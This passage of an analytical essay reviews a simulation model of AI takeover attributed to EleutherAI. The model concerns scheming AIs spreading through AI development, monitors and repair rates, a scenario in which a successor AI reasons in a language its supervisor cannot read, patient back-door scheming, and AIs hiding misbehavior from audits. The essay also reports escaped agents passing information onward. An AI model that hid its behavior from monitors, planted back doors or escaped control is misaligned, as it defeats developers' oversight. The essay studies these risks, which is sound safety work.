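Observed misbehavior is still a poor alarm. These percentages average out to 35% only if about a fifth of worlds get the good reading at parity, so about two-thirds of the worlds that end well must get the bad reading. A government that halted AI development whenever observed misbehavior rose would often stop a project that would have ended well. A good reading is also unreliable, since 40% of the worlds that get it end badly. For every good path in the sample, EleutherAI found a bad one whose observed misbehavior stayed within two percentage points of the good path's indefinitely.

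EleutherAI suggests that developers learn more by testing old models with new audits. Suppose a model's developers saw misbehavior in 2% of its tasks, and later audits of the same model find 3%, then 3.8%, then 4% repeatedly. The true rate is probably about 4%, so the developers originally saw about half of the misbehavior. Anthropic's scores for older models do tend to rise when it reruns them with newer audits, as the simulation implies they should. But the scores are still rising, so they don't yet reveal the true rate. Scores would also rise if the newer audits raised more false alarms.

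EleutherAI also expects an upward bend to come with evidence that misbehavior passes from one model or session to another. NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) reports that escaped OpenAI agents passed information to later generations of agents. This is a hint of such transfer, but it is far less than shaping how the next model is trained.

### A sudden jump in leakage

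EleutherAI keeps leakage constant, which in effect assumes that the scheming curve is flat. A cooperative developer is as likely to produce an uncooperative AI by accident at high capability as at low capability, and the uncooperative share rises only because self-propagation takes over and oversight weakens. EleutherAI acknowledges that leakage might be expected to rise, because more capable AIs will pursue broader goals that conflict more often with the rules on their behavior. It chose a constant rate anyway, partly because it had already counted all of today's misbehavior as self-propagating, which overstates the current problem. Its random samples did include leakage rates as high as 0.95.

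EleutherAI also tried a version in which the curve rises abruptly, based on *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress. In the scenario, a model called Agent-3 isn't actively working against its developers, but its successor, Agent-4, is. Agent-4 supplies about seven times as much effective labor and arrives within four to six months. Agent-3 is supposed to supervise Agent-4's training but can't understand the internal language Agent-4 thinks in. EleutherAI represents the change as a jump in leakage to 0.9, so that nine-tenths of honest efforts to build the next AI go wrong.

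In the simulation, the uncooperative share reaches about 25% by the time AI labor is ten times human labor. Leakage then jumps, and by a hundred times human labor the takeover is nearly complete. Observed misbehavior rises noticeably after the jump, then falls as the AIs get better at evading detection. For contrast, EleutherAI compared this with a gradual path to the same end, in which leakage is 0.47 throughout and uncooperative AIs already do nearly 40% of the work today. Developers on that path see only 7% of misbehavior and never get an obvious warning, though EleutherAI considers such poor observation implausible.

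The scenario also has a branch in which the developers recover by slowing down and returning to AIs whose reasoning they can read. EleutherAI finds that repair and monitoring would both have to become thirty times as productive to keep the uncooperative share just above 10% with leakage at 0.9. It estimates that the scenario's developers slow progress tenfold and spend ten times as much on safety. If diminishing returns mean that the extra spending yields only about three times the result, the slowdown and the spending together give roughly a thirtyfold improvement.

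I wouldn't read much into this agreement, because EleutherAI had to guess most of the inputs from a story and says that leakage of 0.8 or 0.99 would give very different answers. Filters would also destroy about 60% of the AIs' work in this recovery, according to the equations, and few companies would tolerate that for long.

### What the model leaves out

The model doesn't capture patient scheming well. If an AI behaves well in 999 tasks out of 1,000 and uses the last one to install a back door, it adds only 0.1% to the uncooperative share. An AI that often exaggerates its test results adds far more and may be much less dangerous. A catastrophe could therefore happen even if the share stays below 10%, and a 25% share doesn't mean a 25% chance of catastrophe.

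The model also counts all current misbehavior as self-propagating, although EleutherAI says that most of it isn't. If only a tenth of it were, uncooperative labor would settle at about 1.5%. Whether the central result is alarming depends largely on this assumption, and no one has measured the true proportion. EleutherAI thinks the proportion will grow as AIs need less human help, which is plausible, but a gradual increase would leave developers more time than the central path does.

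Averages can understate the danger, too. If some uncooperative habits spread more effectively than others, the effective ones will come to dominate, and r will rise. Self-propagation may also vary over time, for example when AIs find a new way to influence training and use it until developers block it. When EleutherAI added moderate swings of this kind to self-propagation and leakage, the share of simulated worlds that ended well fell from 35% to between 25% and 29%, depending on how extreme the largest swings were.

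In the simulation, repairs never hit cooperative work by mistake. In practice, most tasks are harmless, so even a good monitor will flag many of them. Suppose it checks 1,000 tasks, 50 of them uncooperative, and catches half of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It then flags 25 uncooperative tasks and about 48 cooperative ones. Tripling the monitoring could therefore require far more resources than EleutherAI's results suggest.

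Strong penalties could also change how AIs behave. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models competition among families of AIs, some of which spend resources on helping people. When people judge AIs imperfectly, genuine compliance wins only if the penalties for self-serving behavior are neither too weak nor too strong. If they are too strong, AIs do better by appearing compliant or escaping control. EleutherAI's model leaves out this effect, so developers can make repair six times as fast without giving AIs any more reason to hide.

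Lo and Zhao also describe an advantage for helpful AIs that EleutherAI's central estimate leaves out. Copies of one AI can all fail at once, and people may prefer to restore the AIs that have helped them, which would put r below 1 for now. This advantage shrinks as AIs learn to restore themselves or when people can't tell which AIs were helpful, so r would rise with capability instead of staying constant.

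How fast AI labor grows doesn't affect the result of EleutherAI's equations, because everything in them scales with AI labor. But EleutherAI estimates the speed of repair in calendar time, with known misbehavior halving in about four months. If AI labor doubled every three months, the fast end of EleutherAI's range, and repairs took as long as they do now, the speed of repair relative to the growth of AI labor would fall from 1.27 to about 0.76. With the other central values unchanged, the long-run result would be takeover instead of a 25% share.

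Finally, deception could make the model's inputs inaccurate. EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, a shorter guide to the model, responds that a deceptive AI can distort what developers see much more easily than it can change the rates of leakage and propagation. That is probably true, but EleutherAI estimates leakage from what developers see. If today's AIs already hide more than half of their misbehavior, the model starts from too low a share.
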